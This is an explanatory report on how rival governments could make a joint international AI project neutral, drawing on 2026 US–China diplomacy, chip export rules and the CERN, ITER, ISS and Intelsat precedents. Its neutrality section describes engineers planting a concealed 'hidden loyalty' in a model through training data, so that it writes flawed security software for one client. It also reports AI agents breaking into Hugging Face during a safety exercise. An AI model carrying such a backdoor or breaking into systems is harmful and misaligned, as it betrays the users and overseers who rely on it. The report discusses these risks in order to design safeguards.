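# How rival powers could check one another in an international AI project

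## What an international AI project is and why rival powers would distrust it

An international AI project is one in which several governments jointly sponsor and oversee the development of advanced artificial intelligence. Brundage argues in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that merging the leading AI efforts into one highly secure and transparent project would have many benefits and deserves more serious study.

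No such project includes both the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. By early December 2026, their governments had agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI accidents to each other, but had agreed on little else about AI. Anything more ambitious would require each government to trust the other not to exploit the arrangement. Rules and technical controls might reduce the need for trust, but only if they address the ways a member could cheat, which depend on how developers make an AI model.

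### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of ability that any developer has reached. Developers produce one in a training run, which starts with a very large set of numbers, called model weights, that do not yet have useful values. Computers feed the model text and other data, measure how far its output is from what the developers want, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this step a great many times, often for weeks or months and on many thousands of specialised chips. Nobody writes the finished weights by hand, and researchers cannot yet reliably tell from the weights alone how the model will behave. A member of the project that suspected another of tampering with a joint model therefore could not settle the matter by inspecting the weights.

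Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run a model. Developers count it in chips or in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Large amounts of compute are hard to hide because the chips fill buildings and draw a lot of electricity. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up only two terabytes, so its weights are easy to hide on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, but they still need chips to run it.

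Several leading developers eventually aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks people can do. A government with sole control of AGI could use it for weapons, intelligence and commerce at once, and to build better AI. Members of a joint AI project therefore have more to fear from a partner's cheating than members of a joint physics laboratory do.

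### Three kinds of body

People who propose international bodies for AI tend to name them after older institutions, and the names cover quite different things.

A joint developer, or "CERN for AI", would train models itself. It is named after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which its member states fund together. An inspectorate, or "IAEA for AI", would check what others do with their chips, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It would not train models. Members of a commercial consortium, or "Intelsat for AGI", would invest capital, hold shares and votes, and earn money from the service. Governments and telecommunications operators built a worldwide satellite network through the original Intelsat.

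The CERN label is itself ambiguous. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) finds many overlapping and competing descriptions of what such a body would do and groups them into five concepts. It proposes comparing the value of these concepts with Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool that examines an organisation's competitors, possible new entrants, substitutes, suppliers and customers.

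Individual proposals vary. Brundage wants to combine frontier AI efforts. *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the European think tank CFG, presents a well-resourced laboratory for building trustworthy AI as a remedy for Europe's weakness in technology. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has promised a European AI Research Council modeled on CERN, a pledge quoted in CFG's *CERN for AI*. Frazier, in a paper for the Lawfare series on the digital social contract, looks to CERN for lessons on how an international body could research AI's risks.

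These projects need very different amounts of trust. An institute that studies risks and publishes its findings has little worth stealing. A European laboratory would bring together states that already share courts and a market. In a merged frontier project, the United States and China, which regard each other as their chief rival, would share perhaps the most valuable model in the world.

An inspectorate could exist without any joint project, and would then police limits on everyone's separate work. A joint developer with rival members could hardly work without an inspectorate, because each member would want to know that the others were not running a second project at home. A consortium would face the same problem, and if shares carry votes, the richest member may also end up in charge.

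### Neutrality

An international AI project is neutral if no member can redirect it, seize what it produces, build in a hidden bias towards itself, or run a secret rival project. Each of these four risks needs its own safeguard.

1. No member can redirect the project. A member with enough votes or enough senior staff might steer training towards its own military needs, or hold back a release that would help a competitor. Voting rules are the safeguard here. One such rule is consensus, under which a measure passes only if no member objects. It prevents a majority from taking the project over, at the price of letting any single member block a decision.

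2. No member can seize the product. The host state, the country on whose territory the facilities stand, has the best opportunity, because its police and soldiers can reach the machines. A thief with access to the weights needs no soldiers at all. The safeguard is shared control of the hardware and the weights. Members could, for instance, encrypt the weights under a threshold key, which they split into n shares so that any k of them restore it and fewer reveal nothing. With five shares and a threshold of four, three members acting together could not decrypt the weights. Any two members could also stop the other three from using them.

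3. No member can build hidden favour into the model. Engineers loyal to one government might slip in training data that gives the model a hidden loyalty, a concealed tendency to serve one party against the interests of the others. The model might, say, write slightly flawed security software whenever the customer was a particular foreign ministry. Tests of the model are the safeguard, and they have to find a tendency that somebody has taken trouble to conceal.

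4. No member can secretly run a rival while the others hold back. The safeguard is verification, the means by which one party gains confidence that another is keeping to agreed rules. Inspectors would have to check declared computing, which its owner has reported to them, and also look for undeclared computing, which its owner has hidden.

All four safeguards need inspections that protect unrelated commercial and military secrets, because members will not admit inspectors who might carry those secrets away. The safeguards also need a response to cheating that a cheat would expect members to carry out, because detection alone does a cheat very little harm.

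A project must pass every test to be neutral. Fair voting does not protect members if the host state can take the weights, and securing the weights does not help if the model already favours one member. A member that obeys every rule inside the project can still defeat its purpose by training a better model elsewhere.

The fear that a rival won't slow down already affects the debate about slowing AI development within one country. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead, because Chinese projects that did not slow would otherwise overtake them. Qian quotes this passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and disputes much of the thinking around it.

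Amodei's condition can be written as an inequality. Suppose a country leads its rival by L months and slows its work by s months. If the rival does not slow, the country stays ahead only while s < L. If the rival slows by r months, the condition becomes s − r < L. A country with an eight-month lead could slow by a year and stay ahead, provided that its rival slowed by more than four months. The country needs to verify r because a rival's promise does not establish it.

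Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI at the governance institute GovAI, doubts that the size of the lead L is what worries Washington. Nobody Qian asked there could say how large a lead would be enough. Evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, yet Americans still describe China as catching up or about to win. Qian concludes that the difficulty is more psychological than technical, and that many accounts of Chinese strength mistake ambitions for achievements. If that is right, inspection would remove only part of the obstacle, because counting chips cannot settle how much superiority a government needs before it feels safe.

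### What Washington and Beijing both confirmed

Diplomacy in 2026 gives a fair indication of how far the US and Chinese governments trust each other. When President Donald Trump visited President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, the two agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. Teams under US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng then held economic talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. Bessent and He set up the AI dialogue and held its first session during those talks, according to a statement by China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

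Xi's state visit to Washington followed immediately. Afterwards both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) carries the Chinese announcement. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but Xinhua kept to "artificial intelligence".

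Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that before the incident channel could operate, each government would have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He suggested that one likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. A similar incident occurred in July, when nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Triolo added that whether the channel lasts would depend on how it protects sensitive information. Full inspection would make protecting such information much harder.

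Neither the dialogue nor the channel includes verification. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that they also have no enforcement mechanism, do not change the balance of AI power, and are not arms control. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that lower the risk of accidental escalation by making rivals less opaque to each other. Such measures can be useful, but they do not bear on any of the four tests of neutrality, because neither government has given up anything that the other would need to check.

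Outside experts have asked for more. Two participants in a dialogue on AI and national security, run since 2019 by the Brookings Institution in Washington and a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, published proposals in September. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report, describes them. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should have authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed red lines against AI that decides on its own to use nuclear weapons, and a military hotline for AI incidents. He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy.

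Neither government had publicly endorsed these proposals when Reuters reported them. The hotline also has critics. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has questioned whether the existing military crisis line is useful, because Chinese officials declined to answer American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023. An AI incident may leave only minutes to respond, but she says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days.

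### What one side reported

Bessent described larger plans for the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries. Exchanging testing methods would help prepare for a joint project, whose members would have to agree on how to examine a model. But Bessent was describing an American expectation, and exchanging methods would not entitle either side to test the other's models.

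Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. His words, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), were looser than the headline. He referred to "any military decisions" at one point and "major military actions" at another. An agreement that covered only major actions would allow AI to make many smaller military decisions without human involvement.

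The Chinese account of the meeting was more general. According to Global Times (2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The report contains no pledge about military decisions. The two accounts are compatible, and Xi may well have said what Bessent reported, but only one government has described the specific commitment. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither side has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They also have not said which operations count as major, so Jiang's worry about identical words with different meanings applies here. The Global Times and Reuters reports on Shenzhen do not mention a further session of the AI dialogue, although both governments had scheduled one for November.

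### The chip rule of November

While the two governments prepared for Shenzhen, the United States tightened its controls on AI hardware. On 16 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule on remote access, which means renting the computing power of chips in another company's data centre. American law already restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but it had been much less clear about Chinese companies that rented the same chips in third countries.

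Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the rule covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a group of listed countries that includes China. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

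That estimate implies 16,000 units per chip, or about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At this peak rate, 750 chips would perform roughly 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, though real clusters achieve only part of their peak.

The rule also requires suppliers to get a licence where remote access is used to train or supply models for the restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre serves any of these companies, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. An international inspectorate would want much the same information about who uses which chips. But under this rule the United States collects it to hold China back. China has not consented, and its foreign and commerce ministries both objected.

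The Commerce Department's announcement attributes the drafting of the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of disagreement within the US government over whether to issue the rule at all. Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue, also heads the Treasury, so he oversees a department that shaped the latest restriction on Chinese computing. These roles need not conflict, since governments often negotiate with a rival and constrain it at the same time, but they give Chinese officials reason to ask whether a limit proposed in the name of safety would also serve to keep China behind.

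### The positions of the two governments

American officials combine talks about shared dangers with a determination to stay ahead in AI. Bessent has named uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups as possible subjects for discussion, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In May he said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead, and in June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" in AI. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

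China presents itself as the advocate of wider cooperation. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and is willing to keep talking to Washington. Chinese officials say that AI must remain under human control and that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. Financial Express' *US-China talks* paraphrases Xi as saying at the White House in September that healthy competition is a race in which each side tries to catch up with the other. Neither the American nor the Chinese statements propose developing AI jointly.

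Each side has also attributed the other's interest in talks to weakness. Bessent said in May that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had called for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times 2026). A government that thinks its rival is negotiating from weakness will tend to read a concession as proof that pressure works, so offering one first becomes riskier for either side.

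Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the limit of what the relationship allows. The United States is ahead, he said, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. The relationship could change, however, and military contacts have grown. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that working groups on crisis communication and dangerous encounters at sea met in November, although work on a memorandum about preventing accidents was going slowly. At the start of December the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, said that Washington sought "strategic stability" with China while insisting on a favourable balance of power in the region. Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year in mid-December, at the G20 summit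 in Miami.

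## What CERN and other joint projects show about rivals working together

Rival governments have built large technical projects together for more than seventy years. CERN, the ITER fusion reactor, the International Space Station and Intelsat are useful comparisons for an international AI project. Their voting rules range from one vote per state to a built-in American majority, and disputes between members affected them very differently. An AI project could copy some of their rules, but it would lack their main advantage, which is that members had little worth stealing from each other.

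### CERN

Representatives of twelve European states approved CERN's founding convention in Paris on 1 July 1953. The conference record on Overheid.nl (1953) shows that these states included communist Yugoslavia and, only eight years after the war, West Germany.

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits the organisation to fundamental research on high-energy particles and closely related work. It bars CERN from any involvement in work for military requirements and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Both rules also appear in the British government's early copy of the treaty, FCDO (1960), so they predate the amendments of 1971. The rules reinforce each other, because a laboratory that publishes everything is a poor place to develop a weapon. Members also gain little by stealing results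 that will soon be published.

Each member state has one vote in the CERN Council, however much it pays. A simple majority settles ordinary matters. Approving a major new programme, appointing the Director-General or changing the scale of contributions requires the votes of two-thirds of all members, and admitting a new member requires the votes of all of them. Contributions are based on national income, averaged over three years. A state that falls more than about two years behind on its payments loses its vote. CERN's staff may not take instructions from any government.

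The convention also has an exception for national security. Members must help scientists and technical information move between them, but a state can withhold anything it thinks would harm its security if shared. The exception hardly affects CERN because particle physicists rarely need secret information. In an AI project, the same exception could cover most of what the members wanted from each other.

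CERN's site lies on both sides of the Franco-Swiss border. Treaties with Switzerland (1955) and France (1965, revised in 1972) define its legal position. Host agreements of this kind normally bar local police from entering without the organisation's permission. These protections are only legal promises, but neither host has had much reason to break them, because a government that seized the accelerator could not move it and can already read its results.

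CERN's most serious recent break was with Russia, an observer rather than a member. Soviet institutes had worked with CERN under formal agreements since 1967, during the Cold War. On 8 March 2022, two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council suspended Russia's observer status. It also withdrew CERN scientists from the scientific committees of Russian institutions, according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*. In December 2023 the Council decided to end the cooperation when the agreement expired on 30 November 2024. These agreements run for five years and renew automatically unless one party gives six months' notice (CERN, 2023). The Council could therefore end the cooperation without showing that Russia had broken any CERN rule.

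CERN's break with Russia did modest harm. Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties* (2024) reports that about 500 scientists linked to Russian institutes stood to lose their place at CERN. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that about 90 found posts with European or American institutions and could stay. CERN and its partners also had to cover Russia's share of running costs, 2.3 million Swiss francs a year, and replace 50 million francs' worth of equipment that Russia had promised for upgrades. Colleagues spent the last two years of the agreement learning the Russian teams' tasks, and CERN's research director thought they had succeeded in most cases.

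CERN kept one link to Russia, its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, near Moscow. *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR* confirms that the CERN Council chose not to end the agreement with JINR, which is formally an international organisation with 16 member countries. Existing work continues, but the two may not start new collaborations (CERN, 2022). Critics find the distinction between JINR and Russia artificial, because Russia supplies nearly 80% of JINR's budget and 93% of its employees. An AI project set up by treaty as an international organisation would face the same difficulty if one member paid most of the bills and employed most of the engineers.

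Borys Grynyov, who represents Ukraine on the CERN Council, warned in 2024 that CERN's link with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Russia gave Russian spies "a backdoor" to the latest science. Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) reports that CERN's press office responded by stressing that the laboratory is peaceful and transparent. That answer is reasonable for a physics laboratory, since a spy could read most of the results anyway, but an AI project that kept its model weights secret could not say the same.

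### ITER

ITER is an experimental reactor under construction in southern France, intended to show that nuclear fusion can work as a source of energy. Its members are the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan, South Korea and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. This makes ITER the best existing precedent for bringing the United States, China and Russia into one advanced technology project.

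ITER's members joined under the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), published in the Official Journal of the European Union. The ITER Council must be unanimous to appoint the Director-General, set the total budget, change how members share the cost or admit a new member. On most other questions, members must try to reach consensus. If they fail, they vote, with votes weighted by contribution. Decisions on safety and licensing also need the agreement of Euratom, the host party. This gives Euratom a veto that other members lack, which is fairly natural because ITER must obey French nuclear law.

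Members pay much of their share in kind, by delivering finished parts of the reactor instead of money. South Korea made four of the nine steel sectors of the vacuum vessel, the chamber that will hold the hot gas, and Europe made the other five. Payment in kind lets every member's companies learn to build fusion equipment, but nobody can finish the machine until the slowest supplier delivers. Europe needed 16 years to make its sectors, and the last one reached the site on 2 October 2026, according to OKDiario's *Europa tardó 16 años en fabricar su parte* (2026).

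ITER's rules on sharing results are more elaborate than CERN's. A member that invents something while working on ITER must give all the others a free, irrevocable licence to use it in publicly funded fusion research. For commercial use, it must offer them terms at least as good as those it gives anyone else. Companies' older trade secrets have more protection. The ITER Organization may use them to build, run and repair the reactor, but if a member wants them for its own research programme, the owner need only make its "best efforts" to sell it a licence or the finished part. An AI project might similarly let all members use a model while a chip supplier keeps its manufacturing methods secret.

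Two other clauses made it easier for rivals to sign. One exempts members from any technology transfer that would breach their own export controls, and the other leaves them free to use what they develop independently. Both would cause much more trouble in an AI project. The American chip controls described above are export controls, so a clause like the first would let the United States withhold the project's most important equipment from Chinese partners. A right to develop the same technology independently would permit the rival programmes that the fourth test of neutrality rules out.

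ITER is years behind schedule. In July 2024 its Director-General, Pietro Barabaschi, postponed the first plasma, the first superheated gas in the machine, from 2025 to at least 2033. Full-energy operation of the magnets slipped from 2033 to 2036, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire* (2026). Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* (2026) gives 2034 as the new starting date, about 18 years later than originally planned, and puts the extra cost of the delay at about €5 billion. Cracks of up to 2.2 millimetres in the cooling pipes of a heat shield caused part of the delay. ITER decided to replace about 23 kilometres of piping and had to lift a section that was already in place back out of the reactor pit.

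A project run by one country might also have had cracked pipes, so it is hard to say how much of ITER's delay comes from having seven members. Fusion researchers can tolerate an eight-year delay far more easily than AI developers could. A joint AI model that arrived eight years late would be useless, and members would have had good reason to build their own in the meantime.

Russia is still a member of ITER. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026; republished in translation by the Armenian site mitk.am) reports that ITER's rules do not allow any member to be removed, and the agreement has no article on expulsion. Russia contributes 9.1% of the project against Europe's 45.6%, including gyrotrons, which heat the plasma, and one of the large magnet coils that shape it. A member other than the host may leave after ten years, but it still owes its full share of construction costs, and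 the licences it has granted and received remain valid.

Olena Lapenko of DiXi Group, a Ukrainian think tank, thinks this arrangement has turned ITER into a sanctions exception that benefits an aggressor. In an article summarised in European Pravda's *Почему РФ сохраняет сотрудничество с европейцами в ядерной сфере* (2026), she objects that Russia gains access to advanced technology, some of which has possible military uses. She cites CERN as proof that the real constraint is political will, not the law. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because CERN only had to let an agreement with a non-member expire. CERN can expel a full member by a two-thirds vote, but only for failing to meet its obligations under the convention, and invading a neighbour may not count as such a failure.

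Lapenko's worry about technology is more serious for AI than for fusion. Under a rule against expulsion, a government knows that its partners cannot take its money and then throw it out, but a member also keeps its access after it becomes an enemy. The drafters of an AI treaty would have to decide which danger was worse. That choice was easier at ITER because a fusion experiment is of limited use in a war.

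### The International Space Station

In January 1998, fifteen governments signed the agreement that sets the rules for the International Space Station. Their space agencies work as five partners: the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and Europe. The agreement reserves the station for peaceful purposes.

The partners in the International Space Station own very little in common. Each pays for its own modules, registers them and keeps legal control over them. Patent law treats an invention made in a module as made in the territory of the partner that registered the module, so the partners do not pool results as ITER's members do. The partners aim to make management decisions by consensus. When they cannot agree, the supporting memoranda generally let the American chair decide.

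The International Space Station's hardware ties Russia and the United States together more tightly than its voting rules do. Russian engines raise the station's orbit, which would otherwise decay, and turn the station when its gyroscopes reach their limit. The gyroscopes are American, as are the solar panels that supply much of the Russian segment's power. Neither side could easily run its segment alone. Between the last Space Shuttle flight in 2011 and the first crewed SpaceX flight in 2020, American astronauts could reach the station only on Russian Soyuz spacecraft.

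The International Space Station partnership survived Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, despite Russian threats to leave. In July 2022, NASA and its Russian counterpart agreed to carry each other's crew members, so that both countries would still have someone aboard if either country's spacecraft were grounded. Mutual dependence probably did more than goodwill to preserve the partnership, since a partner that left would have wrecked its own investment.

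But the partners have been reducing that dependence. SpaceX ended the need for Soyuz seats, and in June 2022 an American Cygnus cargo ship raised the station's orbit, a job that Russian engines normally did. China was never a partner. A 2011 American law largely prevents NASA from working directly with China, which has since built its own space station.

Members of an AI project could try to create the same dependence by having one supply chips, another electricity and a third the data centre. This would work only while everyone needed the shared machines. Russian engineers cannot copy the American solar panels, but an engineer with access to a model's weights could copy the project's main product and take it home. Running the copy would take far fewer chips than training the model did, so dependence on shared hardware would protect the project much better during training than afterwards.

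### Intelsat

Intelsat resembles the AI industry more closely than the other three do, because it sold a valuable service. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research group Forethought, tells Intelsat's history and recommends its early form as a model for developing AGI. Forethought argues that Intelsat shows how an international AGI project might work, but does not claim that such a project would be a good idea.

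In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements to set up a worldwide satellite telephone and television network. Members put in capital and paid for the service, and they received a return on their investment and free access to the system's inventions and technical data. A private American company, COMSAT, managed the network for roughly its first 15 years.

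Each member's expected use of the network determined both its investment and its share of the votes. The United States began with 60.1%, and the rules prevented its share from ever falling below 50.5%. American officials secured this majority partly by choosing which calls to count. The estimate of use started with international telephone traffic but also included domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which added calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

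The United States had a majority of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia together held 8.5%, so even with their support the United States needed some European votes. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. Europe could therefore delay those decisions but could not block them permanently if the other three sided with the United States. In practice members took most decisions unanimously, perhaps because they found compromises or because the smaller members saw no point in voting against the United States.

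The United States used its early control to choose satellites in geostationary orbit, which stay above the same point on the equator, over the lower-orbit system that the telephone company AT&T was developing. Geostationary satellites needed simpler ground stations and served poorer countries better, which suited an American government competing with the Soviet Union for influence in those countries. The system worked well and reached global coverage in 1969. The United States had also clearly steered a joint project towards its own foreign policy while staying entirely within the rules.

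American dominance was temporary because the other members had insisted on renegotiation. The definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the United States at 40% of the votes, however much it used the network. Management passed from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979, and members gained a procedure for setting up separate regional systems. Intelsat faced competition from national satellites in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. With the Cold War over, the United States also had less reason to support the organisation, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

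Forethought regards Intelsat's early years as evidence that a leading country can share control of a strategic technology and benefit from doing so. They are good evidence about the United States and its allies but weaker evidence about rivals, because Intelsat brought together countries that were already friendly and kept the most sensitive technology out of the joint project. American negotiators avoided the United Nations partly because they feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays there, and in 1971 the Soviet Union launched its own network, Intersputnik, which remained small. Members' armed forces kept their secret communications on separate satellites, and American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to learn from the military systems.

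The bargain also depended on everyone expecting the American lead to shrink. European governments accepted poor terms in 1964 because they expected better ones later. If the leader in AI can use its models to build better models, its lead might grow, and it would then have little reason to give up votes in later negotiations. Forethought acknowledges this possibility.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

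CERN can publish its results and give its members equal votes because the knowledge it produces has little direct military value. But a thief who copies a trained AI model can use it. Publishing the weights would make theft pointless, but only by giving the model to everybody, including criminals and governments outside the project.

A ban on military work would also be harder to enforce in an AI project than at CERN. CERN's ban limits what its scientists study, and a measurement of the Higgs boson has little military use. But a model that finds flaws in software can help an attacker or a defender, depending on how somebody uses it after training. Some projects do restrict use. According to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025), JINR declares that its results may be used only for peaceful purposes. But Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works at CERN, says that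 Vladimir Putin held a meeting about defence and security at JINR in June 2024. ITER's agreement also allows members to use its technology "solely for peaceful purposes". It provides for consultation if problems arise, but it creates no inspectors to look for them.

None of the four projects has had to check whether its product secretly favoured one member. A satellite can serve one region better than another, but the other members can see that from the plans. The laws of physics that a research project studies are the same for every member. The voting rules and cost-sharing methods carry over to AI fairly well, but the protections against seizure and hidden loyalties would have to come from elsewhere.

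Forethought also argues that the potential profits from AGI are far greater than those from satellites, so allies might accept a small share on terms that favour the United States. The United States also depends on other countries more than in the 1960s, above all on Taiwan's TSMC, which makes advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print them. This gives allies more bargaining power, although it might slow the talks. The military uses of AGI are a bigger obstacle, and Forethought proposes limiting full membership to a few close allies, such as the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand).

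### Whether a CERN for AI distracts from building an inspectorate

Some supporters of an international AI treaty think a CERN for AI would be a distraction, and they object to each version of the plan for a different reason. Merging the leading companies into one project and pausing all other frontier work would make a real difference to safety, but the companies show little sign of agreeing to it. A new public laboratory would be easier to set up, but it would probably remain behind the leading companies and would not restrain them. A centre for safety research would produce useful knowledge but could not make developers apply it. These critics think enforcement and political will are what is missing, and that governments should first agree on red lines that no developer may cross, then create an inspectorate like the IAEA to check compliance.

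The European plans for a laboratory to build trustworthy AI are a good test of this criticism. CFG's 2024 report proposes spending €30–35 billion over three years on a laboratory with one central hub for researchers and one to five separate computing sites. Under CFG's 2025 blueprint, a board of member countries would have ultimate control, advised by two independent expert boards, one on the project's mission and one on scaling up and releasing models. The first members would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, together with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Others could join later in lower tiers with less access to sensitive technology.

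CERN has a duty to publish, whereas CFG wants openness "where responsible" and security "where necessary", and expects some income from licensing technology and renting out computing capacity. Neither China nor the United States is among the proposed members, so the plan is also far from a project between rivals.

The critics are probably right that such a laboratory would not slow anyone else down. The blueprint notes that Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, more than twice what CFG wants for three years. CFG replies that money is not everything, pointing to DeepSeek, a relatively poorly funded Chinese company that had just produced strong results. If so, a European laboratory might do well, but low-budget competitors could also appear elsewhere, outside the project's control.

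The case for a joint project is stronger if the project includes the rivals. Countries race partly because each fears what the other would do with AGI, and a government that was sure of a fair share of a joint AGI would have less to gain from building its own first. Forethought says briefly that including China and other competitors could reduce racing and the risk of war. An inspectorate alone can catch a country that races, but it gives countries nothing in return for holding back.

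A simple inequality shows how the two approaches fit together. Let A be the value to a member of having AGI alone and B the value of its share in the joint project. A secret rival project costs c and has a probability p of getting there first. Inspectors discover it with probability q, and the member then loses F. Secretly racing pays if

p(A − B) > c + qF.

Suppose that A = 100, B = 40, p = 0.3, c = 5 and F = 50. The left side is 18. If inspectors have only a 10% chance of discovering the project, the right side is 10 and cheating is worthwhile. Raising that chance to 50% deters cheating because the right side rises to 30. Keeping it at 10% but doubling the member's share to B = 80 also deters cheating, because the left side falls to 6. A larger share in the joint project can therefore make up for some weakness in inspection. But if having AGI alone were worth 1,000, the left side with the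 original share would be 288, while the right side could not exceed 55 even if inspectors were certain to discover the project. The members would then need a much larger penalty, or a much smaller chance that a secret project could succeed.

ITER gives some reason to doubt that sharing alone would stop a race. Its members have a right to one another's inventions from the project, but they still run their own programmes. Techniques de l'Ingénieur, using an IAEA database, counted 116 public and 66 private fusion projects around the world in February 2026. The comparison is imperfect, because some of these projects support ITER and fusion researchers have no safety reason to stop competing. Still, AI companies and governments have at least as much money at stake.

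The argument for agreeing on red lines before building an institution also has a weakness. Its supporters often cite nuclear history, but the IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before governments began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose limits it now checks. It started with a modest job and was already in place when governments were ready for stricter rules. An AI inspectorate could start the same way, and its staff would gain experience that a later joint project would need.

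The membership problem is harder to solve. Forethought considers a project among a few allies much more feasible than one that includes China, and suggests starting with the allies and offering others limited access later. But with only limited access to the joint model, China would still have a strong reason to build its own.

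## Membership, voting and consensus

Before joining an international AI project, a government will want to know what the other members could do against its wishes and what it could stop them from doing. If a project has n members with one vote each and a measure needs k votes, any k members can pass a measure and any n − k + 1 members can block one. These two numbers always add up to n + 1, so raising k makes the project harder to take over but easier to paralyse. With ten members and a simple majority, six can pass a measure and five can block one. Under consensus, all ten must agree, so any one member can block a measure.

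### The price of consensus

How often a consensus rule blocks measures depends on how often members object. If each member independently has a 5% chance of objecting to a typical measure, the chance that none of n members objects is 0.95^n, which is 60% with ten members and 28% with twenty-five. A two-thirds rule among ten members requires seven votes, so a measure fails only if at least four members object, which would happen about one time in a thousand.

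Governments tend to object together, because allies consult each other and a measure that alarms one government usually alarms several. If four of the ten members always vote together, and as a group object 5% of the time, a vote that needs a two-thirds majority fails at least 5% of the time, compared with 0.1% if each member objected independently at that rate.

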